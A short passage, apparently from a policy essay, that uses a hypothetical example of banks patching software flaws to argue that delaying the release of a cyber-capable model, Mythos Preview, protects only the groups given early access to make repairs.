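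The example of the ally's banks shows how both sides can be right about a model like Mythos Preview. If the company released the model to everyone in week ten, attackers could search for the 1,400 flaws that the engineers had not yet repaired. By week 24 the engineers would have repaired them all, and a release would do these banks far less harm. If a rival then published the weights of an equally good model in week 40, the banks that had early access would be fairly safe, but banks in a country that had been refused access would still have all 2,400 flaws, with attackers looking for them.

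A delay therefore protects only the people who can use it to make repairs. Anthropic's reason for waiting in April was sound, but it also required Anthropic and the American government to bring in foreign banks, software maintainers and regulators quickly, under terms those groups could read beforehand. The European Union's cybersecurity agency waited five months after the April announcement to be brought in, and Anthropic had expected rivals to catch up in as little as six months from June.
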